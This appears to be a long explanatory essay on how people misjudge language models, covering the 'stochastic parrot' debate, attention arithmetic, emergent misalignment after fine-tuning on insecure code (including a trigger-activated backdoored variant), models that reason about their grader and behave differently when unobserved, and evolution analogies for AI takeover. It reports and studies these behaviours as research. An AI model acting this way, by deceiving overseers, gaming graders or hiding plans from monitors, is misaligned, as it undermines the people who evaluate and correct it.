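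### What the parrot paper argued

Linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the term "stochastic parrot" famous in a 2021 paper. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that language models might be becoming too big. They pointed to the energy that training consumes, citing an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one procedure that included a search for the best network design, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They also argued that text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and that developers were collecting datasets too large for anyone to document.

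Bender and colleagues argued that language models don't understand language and succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating its form. They saw a danger in this because people tend to find meaning in fluent text even when there is none. A model that has picked up abusive language and prejudice from its training data can therefore produce text that readers take seriously, and some of those readers may then discriminate against others. Bender and colleagues recommended weighing the costs first and collecting only as much data as developers could curate and document.

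The lack of understanding was one of their reasons for concern, but Marta uses much the same idea as a reason not to worry. Lin describes how this happens. The phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique, people repeated it without the rest of the argument, and it became a general theory of what language models are.

Public arguments about the phrase have often been about minds. Tyson recalls in *LLM?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to the paper by posting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender thought he had missed the point. Her view is understandable, since the costs of training and the bias in the data would be the same even if people were stochastic parrots too. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck debated whether chatbots really understand.

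Bender herself has sometimes made a stronger claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. This goes too far. The toy's answers have no connection to the question, whereas Lin cites a system that retrieves and combines scientific papers and answered questions about them with 85.2% precision. Experts with PhD-level training, internet access and up to a week for each set of questions reached 73.8%. Bender would be right to make the milder claim that the pretraining loss doesn't distinguish a true sentence from a false one that people write equally often.

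Floridi and colleagues defend a more careful version of the deflationary view. They say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon produces "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion in its training data, without reasoning about the Moon landing. They also say that models generate plausible explanations but don't check them against reality unless developers connect the models to other systems. This exception is important because many deployed systems now have such connections.

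The idea that a language model gives the most common completion also explains some answers better than others. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active as the model reached the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had used the state as an intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Whether that counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition, but it is more than finding the usual next word.

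### What the phrase gets right

People who say that a chatbot only predicts text are often correcting a worse theory, such as the idea that it looks up its answers. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude about an invented person, Michael Batkin, it normally declined to answer. When they switched on internal features associated with familiar names, it told them fairly consistently that he plays chess. The model gave this confident answer with no record of Batkin to look up. Someone who understands that a reply is a plausible continuation, which may or may not draw on a search, has a good reason to check it.

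The other theory is that a human-like mind produces the words. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot that users credited with an understanding it lacked. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent language, much as people see faces in clouds. They warn that this tendency may persist even when people know they are talking to a machine.

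A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of how it works. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying a 1 to the next column, but the calculations the researchers had traced inside the network were quite different.

So the phrase can improve someone's calibration if it replaces the belief that chatbots are databases or people. It does harm when the listener takes it as a complete account. These experiments show that the complete account is false, but they tested models, not listeners. They can't show whether explainers leave viewers with that account, as the first step of the three-step hypothesis requires.

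### From a planned rhyme to a dangerous plan

The opposite inference is just as tempting. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented the rhyme experiment as evidence against the view that AI models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines", and raised the question of how much further ahead they might be able to plan. Someone who had relied on the claim that a model only predicts the next word could read this and conclude that AI models are scheming.

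Choosing "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing the line shows that training on the next word can produce a model whose internal activity prepares for later words. Pursuing a harmful goal over days while hiding it from the people in charge would require a goal that lasts beyond one reply, a way to act on it, and the ability to avoid detection, and the planned rhyme doesn't show any of these.

Hanna and Ameisen think the finding matters for risk because it bears on how models are monitored. Researchers have caught models working towards secret goals by reading the models' written reasoning. That method would miss any complex planning a model could do without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but recommend watching for it as models grow.

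They also suggest why pretraining may do little to encourage planning. When a model trains on the sentence "She is an accountant", it continues from "an" even if it predicted "a", so its mistake doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, and a bad early choice can keep it from earning the reward. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, "it only predicts the next word" will become a worse guide to what models can do as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

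## Transformer diagrams and the attempt to predict what a trained model will do

To find out whether a model had planned a rhyme, researchers had to alter its internal activity and see what it wrote. Popular explainers instead follow a sentence through a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and show each step of the calculation. Seeing every step mostly doesn't let a reader predict the kinds of chatbot behaviour that people worry about, although she might expect it to. Trained models have surprised even specialists who know the calculation thoroughly.

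### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The 3Blue1Brown lesson *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) points out that the word "tower" starts with much the same vector in every sentence. If "Eiffel" comes just before it, the vector should shift towards things like Paris and iron. If the full phrase is "miniature Eiffel tower", the vector should also move away from large things. Attention is the part of the network that passes this information between tokens.

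The lesson's main example is "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". The network multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Sanderson and Sun describe the query of "creature" as a question about whether any adjectives come before it. The keys of "fluffy" and "blue" match that query, so the network adds large shares of their values to the vector for "creature".

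The formula for all tokens at once is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values. *QK*ᵀ gives each pair of tokens a score, which is high when one token's query points in a similar direction to the other's key. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as it turns a model's scores for possible next words into probabilities.

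Suppose that "creature" draws on only two tokens, "fluffy" with a scaled score of 2 and "a" with a scaled score of 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the value of "fluffy" is (10, 0) and the value of "a" is (0, 10), their weighted average is

0.88 × (10, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 10) = (8.8, 1.2)

The network adds this result to the vector for "creature". Each such calculation is called an attention head. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads that run in parallel.

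*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page that runs GPT-2, a small older model, in the browser. Users can enter their own sentences, see the vectors passing through the network, and move a temperature slider to watch the probabilities of the next word change. More than 490,000 people have used the page.

The researchers compared the tool with a blog post and with 3Blue1Brown's transformer videos in a study of 90 people who said they knew little about generative AI. Those who used the tool got 73.3% of a seven-question quiz right, significantly more than either other group. But the video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool group did. Cho and colleagues suggest that a coherent video may create an illusion of understanding.

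This gives the second step of the three-step hypothesis some support, since two groups felt equally well informed although one knew less. But nobody took the quiz before studying, and no group went without an explainer, so the study can't show how much the video raised confidence or knowledge. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, partly for failing questions about the particular material they had studied. The quiz covered only the mechanism, such as what queries and keys do, so someone could get every question right with no idea how a model would respond to an unfamiliar request.

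### One architecture, many possible models

The diagram describes a model's architecture, which is the same before and after training. Training changes the numbers in the matrices, which start out random, and turns a model that writes gibberish into one that can write an essay. In the example above, different matrices could have given "fluffy" a score of 0 and "a" a score of 2, and the same formula would then have produced (1.2, 8.8).

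The attention formula fits on one line, but GPT-3's attention heads contain just under 58 billion learned numbers, about a third of the model's weights. Sanderson and Sun tell readers that their example of adjectives describing a fluffy creature is made up, and that the behaviour of real attention heads is much harder to work out. As with the rolling ball, viewers may remember the example more easily than the caveat.

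The architecture supports some correct predictions. Because every token gets a score with every other token, a text of 1,000 tokens produces a grid of a million scores and a text of 2,000 produces four million. Marta could therefore predict that standard attention requires a lot of computation for very long documents. She could also predict that the end of a sentence won't change the vectors of the words before it, since GPT-style models block information from later tokens. These predictions hold whatever the weights are, but she can't tell from the diagram whether a chatbot flatters its users or lies to them, because that depends on the weights.

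### Reading attention weights as reasons

Attention weights may not solve this problem, even though anyone with access to a model can inspect them. Researchers often used these weights to explain a network's decisions before Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. For example, if "creature" gave 0.88 of its weight to "fluffy", they might conclude that the model relied on "fluffy". Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of each word's importance. They also found that a trained network could still make equivalent predictions after they replaced its attention weights with quite different ones.

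In the arithmetic above, for example, if "fluffy" and "a" both had the value (5, 5), the result would be (5, 5) whatever the weights were. A weight of 0.88 would look like a strong reason for the output, even though changing it would make no difference.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A real network produces its attention weights and its predictions together, so it might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. They proposed searching for misleading attention by training whole models instead, and concluded that the earlier work hadn't shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

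Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. A coloured map of attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. Such maps are also hard to interpret in a deep transformer, because by the later layers the vector for "creature" already contains information from "fluffy", so a head that attends to "creature" may be picking up information from the adjective.

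Interpretability researchers now often alter a model's features, as in the rhyme experiments. This gives better evidence of what causes a behaviour than a high attention weight does. But they usually start with a behaviour they have already seen and search for the features that cause it. They can't yet predict everything a model will do from its weights.

### A model trained to write insecure code

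A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, later published in *Nature*, let specialists compare their expectations with a result. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. The researchers' dataset had 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for code with a reply that contained a security flaw, and nothing in them indicated that the code was unsafe.

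The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who was fed up with a husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

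The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers also trained comparison models to narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code, with the same requests, showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, although its training replies were identical to those of the misaligned model. So the flawed code wasn't enough to cause the effect, and it mattered whether the assistant appeared to be inserting the flaws without telling anyone.

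The researchers also considered whether fine-tuning had simply worn away the model's safety training. They compared it with a "jailbroken" model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, including one for a napalm recipe, yet it gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often. Another version wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It also behaved normally on other subjects unless the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger could have missed the problem.

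Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising possible results would be. According to The Decoder, the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking before publication guards against hindsight bias, since people who already know a result tend to feel they would have predicted it.

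The survey is weaker as a test of calibration. Respondents rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, and someone who correctly gives an outcome a 5% chance should still be surprised when it happens. One striking experiment also can't show how often researchers are wrong. But the respondents study how AI systems go wrong, and their knowledge of transformers hadn't led them to expect this result. The diagram probably couldn't have helped, because the models trained on secure and insecure code had the same architecture.

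### Explanations after the result

The leading early explanation came from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They then searched a collection of 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most important one corresponded to a "toxic persona", a type of character the model had apparently learned from its original training text. Strengthening this feature made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

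On this account, a model that learns to give bad answers without admitting it becomes more like the characters in its training text who would do that, and such characters tend to be unpleasant in other ways. This would also explain the result of the educational version, in which the assistant was only doing what the user asked. Training a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the effect.

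*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the relevant pattern exists before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed a small set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned up to 45.4% of the time.

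Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that data tended to draw more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. They found no such pattern when they simply told a model to play an evil character. Rewriting the bad advice in the fine-tuning data as computer code made it much less effective at causing misalignment.

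These accounts may be partly compatible, since prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data could bring out a persona more easily. But Li and colleagues also found a "misalignment direction" in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model became more misaligned, which is hard to explain if one shared persona causes the misalignment in every case.

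Malicious data may not be necessary to produce misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) met the criteria for misalignment after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the reason the effects of narrow training spread so widely as unresolved. It also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

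Marta could easily misread this research as proof that her chatbot is hiding an evil character. The ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. She would also be wrong to dismiss the risk, because a developer who didn't know about the effect would have had no particular reason to stop early.

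### Whether anyone could predict it now

A forecast is more impressive than an explanation fitted after the event. The correlation Li and colleagues found uses only information available before fine-tuning, but they chose the layer of each network where it was strongest, though many other layers showed the same pattern. They also averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts. Their measure indicates which prompts are most likely to draw malicious answers from a model that becomes misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. A developer also wants to know whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

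Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as flattery or deception. The test used models and datasets that the researchers had held back, and the fault increased in about 22% of cases.

The researchers first asked leading AI models to make the forecasts. The AI models saw 100 of the training examples and a description of the model, and they could surely have explained the attention formula as well as any video. They did little better than chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The score is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the fault increased above a randomly chosen case where it didn't.

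A forecaster built for the task scored 0.80 at ranking the cases, and its probabilities were also well calibrated. It used an AI model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with the target model's behaviour before fine-tuning and the frequency of each fault in earlier experiments. When the researchers gave the same information to a leading AI model without the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. Their average squared error was 0.206, worse than the score of about 0.17 from answering 22% every time.

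Emergent misalignment is now partly predictable from the training data and from records of what happened to other models. Researchers knew to look for a broad push towards bad behaviour because emergent misalignment had already surprised them, and the next unexpected effect might not appear in such records. The evidence also covers only datasets of 1,000 examples and faults measured with multiple-choice questions. Because the forecasters were AI systems, it doesn't show how well human experts would have done.

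### Guessing from one answer to the next

Most people form expectations about a chatbot's next answer by seeing it answer another question, not by inspecting its training data. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

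A human expert's success on one problem is often a good guide to their success on a similar one. That reasoning failed in several of the examples. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation but got a basic sum wrong. It correctly identified Claire's final position after a series of position changes in a football match but failed on an almost identical question about Alice. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

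Vafa and colleagues show how a more capable model can do worse in practice when users misjudge its abilities. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who judges the first model correctly gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. If the user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

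The experiment suggests that this can happen with real models. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users would rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst when they needed to be 99% sure. However, the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and for this comparison the researchers used a statistical model of people's beliefs rather than asking them about each answer. The eight models are also several generations old, so their particular mistakes are a poor guide to current systems.

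People make similar errors when there is no right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI showed no sign of predicting better.

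This supports the suspicion that people fill gaps in their knowledge of AI with what they know about other minds. Participants projected their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o, but their predictions about people were much more accurate. Using one's own preferences as a starting point seems to cause larger errors when the other party isn't human.

Beliefs also carry over between tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carryover seems reasonable, since a system that does well at one task may well be better than average at others, although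 the researchers expected rational users to start afresh. But people revised their estimates at only about half the rate the evidence justified, so an unjustified first impression could last.

Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher on a questionnaire initially trusted the assistant's accuracy more, though these ratings may have measured confidence more than knowledge. None of these experiments involved an explainer or asked about AI risk. They show that people form miscalibrated beliefs about how models behave, but not that diagrams or videos cause them.

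### What specialists do predict

Specialists partly understand these systems, despite surprises such as emergent misalignment. They have been right about some large trends, above all that models improve with scale. The loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so specialists can estimate a large model's loss from those of smaller ones. In a made-up example, three models have losses of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.43, and each was trained with ten times the computing power of the one before. The loss falls by 10 percent each time, so a researcher could expect about 2.19 from the next model.

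Knowing the transformer's architecture helps explain its success. Sanderson and Sun argue that attention has done well largely because computers can do so much of it in parallel, which makes very large models practical. Someone who understood that in 2017, when the transformer was new, had good reason to expect these models to grow.

Specialists have also made some correct predictions about emergent misalignment. The original team found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer misaligned answers than the larger GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o mini gave almost none unless asked for code. Evans suggested to Quanta Magazine that larger models might be more vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* later found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of the effect in open models.

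Predictions like these describe averages. A forecast that the loss will reach 2.19 doesn't specify which mistakes the model will stop making, and a correlation of 0.67 allows many exceptions. That study found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model, using different data and a different measure. A specialist can therefore make well-calibrated predictions about the next generation of models as a whole and still have to test a particular model to find out what it does.

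## Reward as a treat and training as evolution: analogies in the argument over AI danger

Developers can test existing models, but many arguments about AI risk concern systems that don't exist yet, so people often make these arguments by analogy with familiar things. One common analogy compares a model in training to a dog that gets treats, and another compares training to evolution. Either could leave a reader more worried than the evidence justifies. Learning that the analogies are flawed could also leave a reader too relaxed, because a flawed argument for danger doesn't show that AI is safe.

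### What a reward does to a model

Explainers often say that developers reward a model for good answers, much as an owner gives a dog a biscuit for sitting. The dog sits to get the biscuit, and if it could open the biscuit cupboard, it would have no need to sit. Someone who hears this comparison might conclude that a clever enough AI will seize control of whatever supplies its rewards.

In reinforcement learning, however, a reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model's weights. A simple version of the rule, called policy gradient, is

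change in weights = *η* × reward × gradient of ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and *η* is the step size, as in gradient descent. The gradient of ln *p* points in the direction that increases the action's probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing.

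Suppose that a model chooses between actions A and B and has one adjustable score for each. Both scores start at 0, so softmax gives each action a probability of 0.50. The model happens to choose A and the reward is 1. The gradient of ln *p* is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for A's score and −0.50 for B's. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the new probability of A is

e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 1.65 ÷ 2.26 = 0.73

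A reward of 2 would have raised the probability of choosing A to 0.88. If the model chooses A again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.82.

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The training program computes it after the model has acted, and the rule doesn't require the model to receive the number or represent it anywhere. Many training methods also subtract the average reward first, so a "treat" can make a behaviour rarer. If the model's actions earn 2 on average and A earns 1, A's reward counts as −1, and its probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.27.

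The analogy also leads to a wrong prediction about what happens after training. If an owner stops giving biscuits, the dog will eventually stop sitting. When developers release a model and stop computing rewards, its weights stay fixed, so it keeps the habits it learned.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner based an influential 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", on this point. Turner had written a PhD thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and had once believed the opposite.

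He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can have only one of them. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action, which are about rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it still has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing it would change the robot's weights so that it cared about the button, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

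Some theorems seem to guarantee that reinforcement learning ends with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that they rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as the agent exploring every option. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it. Most people never try it, so the reward never reinforces the habit.

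Saying that training selects for reward doesn't help either. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right shows that this can happen.

Turner's critics disagree about how far the argument extends. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an AI forum, the writer Gwern thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Others object that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of systems that excludes language models. Some also point out that some people pursue drugs above everything else. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, but he expects it to be a secondary motive in most intelligent agents.

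Part of the dispute is about what "reinforcement learning maximises reward" means. The phrase describes the training algorithm, which is designed to search for weights that earn more reward. It doesn't establish whether the trained model also aims at reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a model would have no concept of reward early in training, so there would be no reasoning about reward for training to reinforce. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training won't by itself produce a model whose main goal is the reward signal.

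He also argues that cheating by models isn't evidence against his view. A coding model that writes in the expected answers to its tests has found a loophole in the task, and it could do this without caring about its reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers encouraged a model to exploit increasingly serious loopholes. When they then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, it did so in well under 1% of trials.

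### Models that reason about their grader

More recent evidence makes reward-seeking look more likely than it did in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI was still training. Researchers asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data beside the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

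A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so reading its reasoning isn't enough. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed the beliefs instead. They trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leaders preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured

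grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

Suppose that the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 40 points, so the model follows the grader's preference. The gap would be negative if it followed the leaders' preference and zero if it followed neither. The two preferences must conflict because a model given only text saying that graders like comprehensions might write more of them for another reason. It might have inferred that users like them too, or the text might have mentioned them so often that the model used them more.

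Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap stayed comparatively close to zero.

A similar change appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. Whether it kept the promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so late in training than early on. A model like this could pass a safety test because it believes the grader rewards honesty, then behave differently when it believes no one is grading.

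The researchers checked that the measure worked by applying it to a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. That model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The picture of the dog is therefore partly right about some language models, though for a different reason. Dogs want biscuits because they like the taste, but these models had read about graders, and reinforcement learning apparently made them more likely to act on that knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that they valued reward for its own sake, because the definition also covers a model that pleases the grader for some other purpose. It also doesn't show how common the behaviour is in released products. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity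 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

Someone who learned from Turner's essay that reward is only a multiplier could easily have become too reassured. The formula shows that a model doesn't have to represent reward, but it doesn't rule out that a particular model does.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the worry about reward-seeking to related goals. It argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads to well-rewarded behaviour without roundabout reasoning, and that the same is true of other goals, such as having influence once developers deploy the model. The term "fitness-seeker" is slightly awkward because it comes from biology, and the best-known argument from biology is that selection doesn't produce creatures that seek fitness.

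### Contraception, junk food and squirrels

That argument is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned for years about AI more capable than people. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, which criticises the argument, lays it out in steps:

1. Evolution optimised humans for passing on their genes.
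2. Humans didn't end up pursuing that goal, and many use contraception.
3. So if developers optimise an AI for human values, they shouldn't expect it to pursue human values.

Soares gave another version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led human ancestors to eat well, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The difference between what people wanted and what kept them healthy had been small, but new technology made it large. By analogy, an AI could be helpful while it has few options and stop when it has many. The book adds that nobody could easily have predicted the details. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) lists ice cream, the sweetener sucralose and the peacock's tail among the book's examples.

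*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why this might happen. Squirrels hoard nuts without any plan to survive the winter and have young in spring. Evolution could produce an instinct to hoard much more easily than a brain that understood winter. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent similarly strengthens whatever most easily improves a model's behaviour. Their example is flattery, which training often rewarded. People's ratings don't clearly distinguish a model that helps them from one that gets them to say it helped, and the two behaviours can differ greatly when a user is losing touch with reality.

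Marta might find the dog and the squirrel equally alarming without noticing that they lead to different predictions. If training is like giving treats, the AI will pursue reward, whereas if it is like evolution, the AI will pursue something that accompanied reward during training. Either goal could make an AI dangerous, but a single model can't have both as its main goal. Turner uses the evolution analogy to argue that selection for reward need not produce reward optimisers, just as selection for genetic fitness didn't produce people who pursue genetic fitness.

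### Where critics say the comparison fails

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution works on two levels and AI training doesn't. Natural selection changes the genome slightly from one generation to the next, while each brain learns during its own lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network's weights directly.

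Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in cities. People who grow up in cities learn there, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one model in two environments.

Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it have been using landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers weren't going to use landmines anyway, so they can learn almost nothing from this. Most of the essay is about a related claim, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but Pope thinks we can learn equally little from evolution about whether AI will share human values.

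Other critics compare training to a person's upbringing. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that learning changes the connections in a brain much as gradient descent changes weights. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too. They conclude that in this case you do get what you train for.

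*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training a model to breeding dogs, rather than to rewarding a dog with treats. Breeders decide which traits to favour and where the animals live, as developers decide on the rewards and the training data. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better, because it adjusts every weight and doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. A language model can also represent an idea such as human welfare, which no genome encodes. But the essay acknowledges that a model can understand what its developers want without being motivated by it. It also describes a scenario in which super-intelligent dogs replace humanity with even more devoted owners.

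### How defenders answer

Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that selection affects only the traits that somebody is checking. Tigers are bright orange, but this barely hurts their hunting because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Similarly, if developers check a model for only some kinds of fault, training could leave others untouched. Dog breeders had the same problem when they chose the pug's flat face and got breathing trouble along with it.

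A second answer is that some of the differences between evolution and training make AI less likely to be kind. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the book's supplement, discusses why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their own toe. One guess is that human ancestors predicted other people's behaviour by imagining themselves in the same position, and that this gave rise to sympathy. An AI has no toes, and it doesn't start with a human-like brain that it could use in this way. This is a fair warning against assuming that every difference is reassuring, but it is also speculative, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about pain and sympathy. The two sides disagree partly about whether that makes the models sympathetic or only good at describing sympathy.

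Defenders also say that developers can't test the situation that matters most, in which an AI has a real opportunity to take over, because a capable AI might recognise a staged one. Similarly, a psychologist couldn't find out how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy by telling them they were the emperor, because they wouldn't believe it.

One reply to Pope about the exploding cars is that his standard is too strict. If people could ignore every precedent whose causes they understood and which differed in some way from the present case, they could ignore most precedents.

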